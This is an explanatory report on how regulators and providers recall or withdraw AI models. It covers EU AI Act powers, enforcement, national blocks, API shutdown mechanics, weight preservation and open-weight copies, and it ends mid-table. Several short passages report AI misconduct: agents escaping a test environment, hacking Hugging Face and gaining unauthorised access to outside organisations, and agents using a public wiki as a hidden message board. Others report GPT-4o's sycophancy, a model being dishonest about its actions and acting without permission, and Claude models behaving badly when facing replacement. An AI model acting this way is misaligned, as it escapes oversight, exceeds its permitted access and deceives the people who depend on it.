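A provider can refuse a measure requested under Article 93, but the European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The official text sets a single ceiling for every offence, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that withhold information or access.

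A request is therefore in effect a legal obligation, though the only penalty for ignoring it is a fine. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) describes the threat to companies as "massive fines or even bans", but Article 93 gives the Commission no way to switch a model off. The article also applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to make a cloud company or an app store drop the model, as the US Congress did with TikTok.

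Many EU laws let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until a company complies. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions such payments but authorises only fines. In theory, a provider could pay one fine and keep its model on the market, although the Commission could presumably fine it again if it did.

Fining a provider also takes time. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that disputed a recall might keep serving the model for months. Most large providers would probably comply sooner, because they sell other products in Europe and few businesses would want to build on a model that the Commission was trying to remove.

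An EU request would be easier to comply with in one respect than the US order of June 2026. The request would concern the EU market, so the provider could block users by location, without checking their nationality, and keep the service running for everyone else.

### Urgent interim measures

The Commission adopted the implementing regulation on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August. Most of it concerns paperwork, but Article 5(3) contains a potentially drastic power. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures against a provider, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs three things:

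- an urgent situation;
- a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects;
- a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that a breach appears likely on first examination.

An interim order could go beyond a withdrawal by cutting off existing customers as well as new ones. Under the AI Act, making a model available includes supplying it for use, and the provider of an API model supplies it again with every answer. For an open-weight model, the order would stop downloads from the provider itself.

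The wording sets no time limit, whereas interim measures under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, last for a fixed period that the Commission can renew. It also applies only before proceedings open. If the Commission discovered an urgent danger after opening a case against a provider, then on a literal reading it could use only Article 93.

It is doubtful whether the AI Act supports this power. The Commission may adopt an implementing regulation only within the limits of the parent law, and it cites two provisions of the Act as its basis. Article 92(6) lets it set out how evaluations work. Article 101(6) lets it adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions interim measures, and an order issued before any proceedings begin would be an unusual arrangement for them. The implementing regulation's recitals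 and statement of subject matter don't mention interim measures either. The EU's legislators knew how to grant such a power, because they wrote one into the Digital Services Act two years before they passed the AI Act.

The Commission's best answer comes from competition law. In *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures against a company even though the regulation then in force didn't mention them. The judges reasoned that a power to end infringements would achieve little if the damage was done before the final decision. The Commission could make the same argument about its power to request a recall, and add that Article 5(3) only sets conditions for using that power. The comparison is imperfect because the competition rules let the Commission require companies to end an infringement, while Article 93 lets it request measures.

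Even if the power is valid, there may be no penalty for disobeying an interim order, because Article 101 does not list this as conduct that can lead to a fine. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to describe the order as a measure requested under Article 93 or penalize the provider for the underlying breach.

The implementing regulation gives a provider facing a fine at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can also see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the full file, and they may not pass on what they read.

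These rights begin with the preliminary findings, so they don't help a provider before an interim order. The provider would have to rely on general EU rules on product inspections, which the AI Act extends to model providers. Those rules normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts against it. In urgent cases, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

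### Enforcement since August 2026

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's newer rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Article 101 makes no such exception for model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

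According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, more than 30 providers received these requests. Most were companies that had no informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not say at first whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say when the report had arrived.

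Regnier went further on 11 September and told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but did not announce any plan to do so. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in public in connection with particular incidents.

In October the AI Office took up two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices,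 according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

By 6 December the Commission had not publicly requested or ordered any measure under Article 93 or Article 5(3). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January.

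Those proceedings would test whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Even if the Act applies, a recall might be the wrong remedy, because there would be nothing to recall if an agent ran on a model that nobody outside the company could use. The Commission might instead try to delay the model's release.

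The AI Office has reasons to move slowly. It has said it prefers to start with technical talks with providers, according to WSGR Data Advisor, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's blog. It is also short of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders in an open letter to use every step available, up to removing models from the market.

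### Older and open-source models

The AI Act generally gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Its duties already apply to models released since then, including Fable 5, which was released in June 2026.

An older model would be difficult to remove before that deadline. The Commission can order interim measures only if the provider appears to have broken the Act, and a provider can hardly break duties that it doesn't yet have to meet. Article 93 does not expressly require a breach for a recall request, so the Commission might argue that a serious enough danger is sufficient. The provider would reply that the grace period would mean little if the Commission could demand the model's removal during it.

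Providers of open-source models can be exempt from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. The exemption applies if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's design and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

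The exemption does not protect an open-source model from a recall request, but the provider could not retrieve copies that other people hold. Hosting a model's file does not make a site such as Hugging Face its provider, so Article 93 does not apply to the site as a host. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most modifications take far less, so the Commission has nobody to ask to recall those versions.

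DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply with the EU's AI Act. By then, people will have had more than two years to copy the weights.

### Powers over AI systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems. Article 20 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must, on its own initiative, immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell distributors and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

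Under Article 79, a national authority that has good reason to think a system poses such a risk must evaluate it. If the authority finds a breach, it tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act adequately, the authority bans or recalls the system in that country. Other member states and the Commission then normally have three months to object. If none does, every member state must take similar action. Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

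For now, national authorities can mainly use these powers to enforce the Act's outright prohibitions and its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including Article 20, until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt from the new duties unless its provider significantly changes its design.

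The Omnibus also moved supervision of some of the best-known AI products from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is in the first group, and Grok, the chatbot in the social network X, is in the second. National authorities still supervise other systems, along with some sensitive uses such as policing and critical infrastructure. If a Spanish start-up built a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the Spanish authorities would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model.

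| Power | What it covers | What has to come first | Pressure on a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 | A general-purpose AI model | The Commission thinks a recall is necessary and appropriate | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation | The same | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | No penalty of its own |
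| Articles 75 to 75c | Systems built on the company's own model or inside a very large platform | Normally a finding that the system breaks the Act | Fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Article 79 | Most other AI systems | An evaluation that finds a breach | A national ban or recall, and national fines |

The AI Office therefore has stronger powers over ChatGPT than over the model inside it. It can order OpenAI to correct or recall the product, inspect OpenAI's premises in the EU, and make the company pay for each day of delay. The Office has to notify the national authorities before it takes a system off their markets. If a national authority asks the Office to act against a system, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

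Draft rules from October would let companies see the AI Office's file only through outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Each of six investigative steps would also restart the five-year deadline for fines, up to a limit of ten years.

The Omnibus also banned companies from offering AI systems in the EU that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers general image tools if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, the corrective measures a provider can reasonably take depend on how it released the system, for example as open source.

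### Privacy orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Outside the AI Act, regulators have mostly tried to stop a service from handling personal data or to block online access to it in their country. They can do either without deciding whether the underlying model is dangerous.

| Service and country | Order | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 March 2023: stop processing the data of people in Italy | EU privacy law: no valid basis for using personal data in training, poor information for users, no age checks | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April |
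| DeepSeek, Italy | 30 January 2025: the same | EU privacy law: inadequate answers about what data it collected and where it stored them | The app was no longer in Italian app stores; DeepSeek denied that EU law applied to it |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | 15 February 2025: suspension of new downloads | Korean privacy law: weak disclosure, and transfers of data abroad without consent | Downloads resumed on 28 April |
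| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026: temporary block | Rules against prohibited content on online services | Conditional return on 1 February |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026: temporary restriction | Communications law on harmful online content | Access resumed on 23 January |

Italy's data protection authority was the first Western regulator to force a major chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, offline. It used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which an authority can ban a company from processing personal data. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing what Italians typed, so it blocked the whole service there and refunded paying customers. In April 2023 the authority listed the changes it wanted, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. OpenAI made enough of these changes to restore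 the service within a month of blocking it.

The suspension covered one product in one country. The model stayed available in Italy through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Italians could still reach ChatGPT by routing their connection through another country. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

The same authority had less success with DeepSeek. It wrote to the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot on 28 January 2025, and they replied that they did not operate in Italy. The authority called this reply completely insufficient and issued its order on 30 January. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could reportedly still use the chatbot on its website or in an app they had already installed. OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Europe, which gave the authority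 leverage that it lacked over DeepSeek.

In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, because the app sent users' data to China without the protection that EU law requires. A store that receives such a report must consider removing the app but does not have to remove it.

South Korea's privacy regulator negotiated with DeepSeek, which admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law and accepted the regulator's recommendation to stop new downloads while it made changes. Existing users kept the app and the website stayed open, so this was a withdrawal. The regulator advised users not to enter personal information in the meantime. In April it found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without their consent, and told DeepSeek to delete them. DeepSeek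 revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores.

An order about data transfers does not affect people who run DeepSeek's open weights on their own computers. A regulator could argue that the weights contain personal data from training, but it would have to make that case separately against each organisation that uses them. Privacy law also generally does not cover purely personal use.

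### Blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 users of X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. Indonesia was the first country to block the chatbot, and Malaysia followed a day later. The Malaysian regulator had already sent X two notices demanding safeguards, and it blocked Grok after X replied mainly by pointing to its system for users to report abuse.

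These blocks worked on the network, so neither country needed the provider's cooperation. A government can tell internet companies to stop connecting users to a website, as many do with gambling and pornography sites. The method is quick, but people can get around it with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. Grok was also built into X, which stayed online.

X's owner tightened the image tool within days, and both countries lifted their blocks after it promised further safeguards. Indonesia reserved the right to block Grok again if the company broke its promises. Many other governments were also pressing the company, so the blocks were not the only reason for the changes. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act that month, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the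 microscope*.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. The measures explicitly allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. Regulators can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

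China also requires services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, so officials know which services exist and who runs them before anything goes wrong. But the Interim Measures cover services in China, so they would not by themselves stop a company from publishing weights for people elsewhere.

As of early 2026, the United Kingdom had no law that let a regulator recall an AI model. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with the companies, sometimes before release. Regulators could still act against particular uses of a model. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, warned Snap that it might have to stop offering its My AI chatbot in the UK until it had properly assessed the risks to children. Snap improved its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in 2024 without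 issuing an order.

The closest British equivalent to the Indonesian block is a court order under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to make internet companies or app stores restrict access to a service that seriously breaks the Act. Ofcom opened an investigation of X over Grok's images on 12 January 2026. The Act mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with other users, so it might not cover a chatbot that only holds private conversations. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

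## Withdrawing a model served over an API

Providers already know how to withdraw an API model because they regularly retire old ones, but in a recall they have much less time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a notice period of at least 60 days for public models, whereas on 12 June 2026 the company had a few hours. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most of its models, unless "safety or compliance concerns" require a faster withdrawal.

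The provider has to work out what the order covers, list every way to access the model, and decide whom to cut off and what to offer them instead. It then tells customers, blocks access, checks from outside that the block works, and keeps a record. It can usually decide later what to do with the weights.

### Settling what the order covers

The provider first writes down which models and users the order covers, when it takes effect and how long it lasts. The wording may be ambiguous. The June 2026 letter concerned "the Mythos or Fable models", which could have included Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that some customers still had. Anthropic cut off only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A provider that is unsure can ask the authority to confirm its reading in writing. If misreading the order could be a crime, the provider may want to suspend any models that might be covered until it gets an answer.

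Without a legal order, someone at the company needs the authority to withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. When bad answers reach a set limit, the system automatically cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who keep getting nonsense. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team on duty follows a written plan and shuts the model down completely without asking anyone.

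### Finding every route to the model

Customers can reach the same model in many ways, and a block on one may leave the others open:

- Apps. These include the provider's own chatbot and coding tools.
- Names in the API. A customer's program asks for a model by name. The name may refer to one dated version, or it may be an alias that points to a version the provider chooses. In a reply to *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the company had listed the alias gpt-4-turbo for shutdown but not the dated version behind it.
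- Cloud resellers. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 both through its own Bedrock service and through the Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates the second, while Amazon operates Bedrock and sets its own retirement dates there.
- Gateways and other products. Vercel's AI Gateway passes customers' requests on to models from several developers, and GitHub's Copilot offered Fable 5 to programmers.
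- Fine-tuned versions. These are versions that a customer has trained further on its own data. OpenAI shuts them down with the original model, but Microsoft gives them a separate schedule on its Azure cloud. A developer in the forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated* reported that some had outlived the official shutdown date.
- Dedicated capacity. OpenAI sometimes lets a developer reserve servers and keep using a model after its shutdown date.
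- Queued and running work. A customer may have submitted thousands of requests for processing overnight, or set an AI agent to work for hours. An agent could be halfway through reorganising a database when its model disappears. If there is time, the provider should refuse new tasks first and let running ones save their work.
- Staff. Employees often use a model through internal tools that a block on customer accounts would miss.

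GPT-4o's withdrawal dates differ across these routes. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a monitoring site, Azure's standard deployments were due to end on 31 March and its other deployments on 1 October. OpenAI will keep two dated versions in its own API until 14 January 2027. Staggered dates are convenient when a model is being retired, but in a recall this schedule would leave a dangerous model available for almost a year after its removal from ChatGPT.

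### Why it is hard to cut off only some users

Suppose an order bars foreign nationals from a model with 200 million users, and the provider's nationality check is wrong for 0.1% of them. The check would misclassify 200,000 people. If 30% of the users were entitled to access, about 60,000 entitled users would lose it by mistake, and about 140,000 barred users would keep it.

The second group matters more to the provider, because each person in it could be a separate breach of the order. The provider could make the check stricter, but that would turn away more people entitled to access. Speed is also a problem, because a system that checked 1,000 users a second would need more than two days to check 200 million.

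A business customer may use a single API key (a password for programs) for thousands of employees and for its own customers, so the provider cannot tell from the key who is using the model. Even a user's passport would not always show whether the US rule on deemed exports applies to them, because the rule treats a foreigner with a green card like a citizen.

A provider could sort its users in three main ways:

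| | Location blocking | Identity checks | Verified businesses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider checks | Where the user's internet connection appears to be | Documents that show who the user is | Which organisation holds the account |
| Speed | Hours | Probably weeks for a large service | Days for a short list |
| Who gets through wrongly | Anyone who uses a virtual private network | People with forged or borrowed documents | Barred employees, if the business doesn't check its own staff |
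| Who loses out wrongly | Permitted users who are travelling | People without the right documents, or who won't share them | Individuals and small firms |
| Best use | An order limited to one country or market | An order about certain kinds of people, with time to prepare | A high-risk model that a few organisations badly need |

Location blocking would suit an EU recall, but an order like the one of June 2026 requires identity checks, which the provider would need to have in place beforehand. These checks would also leave the provider holding identity documents for millions of people, which would be a target for theft.

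When the deadline is short, the safest course is to block everyone and then readmit users as the provider verifies them, starting with organisations that do essential work. Mythos 5 returned roughly this way. This makes lawful users wait, but it spares the provider from having to classify 200 million people in an afternoon.

### Choosing a fallback model

Customers who lose a model need to know what to use instead. The provider can recommend an older or smaller model, but it should first test whether that model has the same fault. In June 2026 Anthropic directed customers to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that matched Fable 5 when Anthropic tested Amazon's findings. A regulator that considered Fable 5's outputs dangerous would therefore have had to object to Opus 4.8 too.

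The provider also has to decide whether to switch customers to the new model automatically. Doing so keeps their applications running, but the new model may behave differently, and customers who don't know about the change can't test for it. Returning an error is more disruptive, but it shows customers that the old model has been withdrawn. Automatic switching with a visible notice seems reasonable for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but a company that uses a model to check drug doses would probably prefer the error.

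### Telling customers and blocking access

O'Brien and colleagues recommend dividing customers into tiers before anything goes wrong. The provider contacts safety-critical users first and directly, then other businesses. An email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. A useful notice includes the model's name and every alias, the time of the cut-off and the reason for it, a recommended replacement, and what will happen to customers' fine-tuned versions and unfinished jobs. If the provider doesn't know when the model will return, it should say so, as Vercel did in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*: "We do not know if or when access to the model will be restored."

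The block should be on the servers that run the model, because removing the model's name from an app's menu does not stop programs that call the API. At 9:26 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Amazon posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). This was about four hours after the government's letter arrived.

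Outsiders can check a cut-off fairly easily. That night, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The model answered until just before 9:59 pm. The next attempt returned a 404 ("not found") error with advice to use Opus 4.8.

That test covered one account on one route. A thorough check would send requests through every reseller and under every alias, using different kinds of account in several countries, and repeat them over several days. Checking names is not enough, because a provider could block the old name and still serve the same model under another. Testers can ask a set of distinctive questions and compare the answers with those collected before the cut-off, and an inspector with access to the servers can look for signs that the model is still running. A working block on an API model doesn't require customers to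 do anything, unlike car and medicine recalls, which often leave many products in use because owners never respond.

The provider should record when the order arrived, how it interpreted the wording, who made each decision and when it closed each access route. It should also keep copies of the notices and test results, and a record of any exceptions it allowed. A regulator may ask for proof that the provider complied, and a customer may sue over the interruption.

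### What goes wrong

Four faults are especially likely:

| Fault | How it appears | What a contract can require | What a fallback plan can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version: a program asks for one dated version and no other | Every request fails | Notice to a named technical contact | A tested list of substitutes for the program to try in order |
| Silent substitution: another model answers without notice | No errors, but the tone, accuracy or cost changes | A label on each answer naming the model, and notice before any switch | Regular test questions that reveal a change |
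| Broken safety-critical workflow | Urgent work stops or piles up | Priority notice, and continued access if the order allows it | Older software, or staff who can do the work by hand |
| Lagging reseller | One route rejects requests while another still answers them | A deadline in hours for the reseller to act | Test accounts at every reseller, and a way for the provider to cut off a slow one |

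Developers pin a model version to keep its behaviour from changing. OpenAI's API has a field that gives a model's planned shutdown date, which a program can check automatically. This would help with a retirement but not with an unplanned recall. Automatic substitutes are more useful in an emergency. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* describes a setting that lets customers choose fallback models in advance.

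In the same week as the shutdown, Anthropic apologised for secretly making its answers worse when it suspected that a user was training a competing model, according to todai's *TODAY'S ITEMS* (2026), a news digest that credits The Verge. The company promised to send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead, with a visible notice.

Contracts can also make a recall harder. Many promise that a service will be available for a minimum percentage of the time, and a provider that owes compensation for every hour of downtime has a reason to restore a dangerous model early. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend exempting safety measures from these promises. Customers should ask for something in return, such as a refund and help moving to a replacement, because the exemption would otherwise let a provider blame safety for an ordinary failure.

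### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI carried out one of the largest voluntary recalls so far when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

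OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the fault. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tended to reward agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt the model was "slightly off", but the formal tests looked good and a small group of users liked the update, so it was released. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time.

This was close to the easiest kind of recall, because the older version lacked the fault and was ready to use, and customers had had only a few days to get used to the new one. Even so, OpenAI took most of a week from the start of the release to complete the recall. The temporary change to the system prompt protected users while the slower repair went ahead.

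### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's next removal of GPT-4o was a retirement, not a recall. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a notice period. Willison (2025) explains in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that one aim of GPT-5 was to spare users a confusing menu of models. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

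Many users objected. One Reddit user, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, called the change a "bait-and-switch" and credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 8 August to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users. Altman also said ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering.

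The reaction points to a difficulty for safety recalls, since the people most attached to a model like GPT-4o may be both those it harms most and those a sudden removal would hurt most. OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A provider could warn these users in advance and point them to human support, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

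Altman had said that users would get "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT on 29 January, 15 days before it took effect. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some were already trying to build their own versions.

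In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to Pearl (2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*), the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Cancelling the release was much simpler than a recall because no customer had yet built anything on the model.

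### Keeping or deleting the weights

An API model is out of use once no server runs it, so a recall does not require the provider to delete the weights. If the provider keeps them, it can restore the model later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Engineers may also need the weights to study the fault, and a court may want them as evidence.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to offer old models again and to let researchers study them. It also made the pledge because some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and because it thinks it possible, though very uncertain, that models have interests of their own. Storing the weights costs little compared with keeping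 a model ready for customers. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that Anthropic's pledge to preserve model weights went beyond anything seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's deprecation policy covers access to its models and contains no promise about weights. Anthropic's pledge has no exception for recalled models, but a lawful order to delete one would override it.

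Somebody could steal stored weights or quietly put the model back into service. Deleting the weights makes most sense when the provider cannot protect them or broke the law in making the model, as in the FTC cases.

It is hard to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. An inspector can confirm that a file is the right one by computing its hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint, then watch engineers erase the file or destroy the drive. This proves that one copy is gone, but does not rule out a backup, a cloud partner's copy or a stolen one. A fine-tuned version has a different hash, so a search for the original's hash would miss it. The company would still have its training data, its code and the knowledge of how to build a similar model.

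An inventory of every copy, drawn up before any dispute, would strengthen the evidence of deletion, as would sworn statements from the provider and its cloud partners, like the one the FTC required of WW. A regulator that wants assurance but may later reverse its decision could instead have the provider encrypt the remaining copies and give the key to an independent body. Like deletion, this would work only for copies that somebody has declared.

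### What deployers can do

A business that depends on a model has no control over a recall, but it can prepare for one. Greenberg Traurig's advice after the June 2026 order is mostly about finding hidden dependencies, and it makes a good starting point:

- Find every use. Check internal tools, agents, test systems and suppliers' products, as well as any software that adopts the newest model automatically. Anthropic's customers can download a record of their usage that shows which key called which model.
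- Choose substitutes, including one from another provider. On 23 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, several other Claude models suffered errors too (The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026)). A company whose only fallback was another Claude model could have lost both.
- Test the substitutes on real work. OpenAI recommends comparing outputs, speed and cost before switching. Customer contracts, data rules or industry regulations may also require a review, which is much easier to do before an emergency.
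- Keep prompts, test questions and fine-tuning data outside the provider's systems. Without them, the business may have to rebuild its application from memory.
- Practise working without AI wherever a failure could hurt someone. Staff who have not done a task by hand for a year may be slow at it.
- Check that suppliers have stopped. A gateway or software vendor might continue sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer intervenes.
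- Record when access ended and which model replaced it.

Most businesses don't need all of this. When GitHub suspended Fable 5 in Copilot on 12 June, it told programmers that the other Claude models were still available (GitHub, 2026). That was probably enough so soon after the model's release. A hospital that had relied on one model for a year would need a much more detailed plan.

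## Withdrawing an open-weight model

A developer can stop offering an open-weight model, but it cannot take back copies that other people hold, and those copies run without a connection to the developer. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a "wholesale rollback" of existing copies is impossible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which could pull a faulty version of its closed model but not gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that now has over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

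### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose 100,000 people download a model, and 99% of them delete it when the developer asks. That leaves 1,000 copies, each as good as the original. If each remaining holder has a one in a thousand chance of posting the file publicly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If instead each holder, including new ones, privately passes the model to one new person a month, there will be more than 100,000 copies again within seven months.

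Deletion on that scale would still help, because 1,000 people can do less harm than 100,000 as long as they don't share the file. But people using the model for crime have the least reason to delete it, so they will be overrepresented among those who ignore the request.

The numbers for a popular model are much larger. Alibaba's Qwen family of more than 460 models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, and other developers had built over 300,000 versions on it, according to company figures reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Hugging Face counts fewer derivatives. Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from Hugging Face's summer report, with about 180 to 210 more appearing each day, and *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives over 170,000 by the autumn. At that daily rate, developers would have uploaded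 more than 3,200 new versions of Qwen in the 18 days that Anthropic and the US government took to settle their dispute over Fable 5.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. LM Studio's *Qwen3.8* page shows 1.1 million downloads through its desktop program alone, and the smallest version needs only 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. If each download were a separate copy and 99% of the holders deleted theirs, 11,000 copies would remain.

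Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model. An automated system may fetch the same file every time it restarts, while a company may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of machines.

### What a developer can still do

The developer has six main options, and all but the first depend on other people. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, because there are no good figures on how many people use open models through online services and how many run them on their own computers.

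| Step | Who must cooperate | What share of use it might reach |
|---|---|---|
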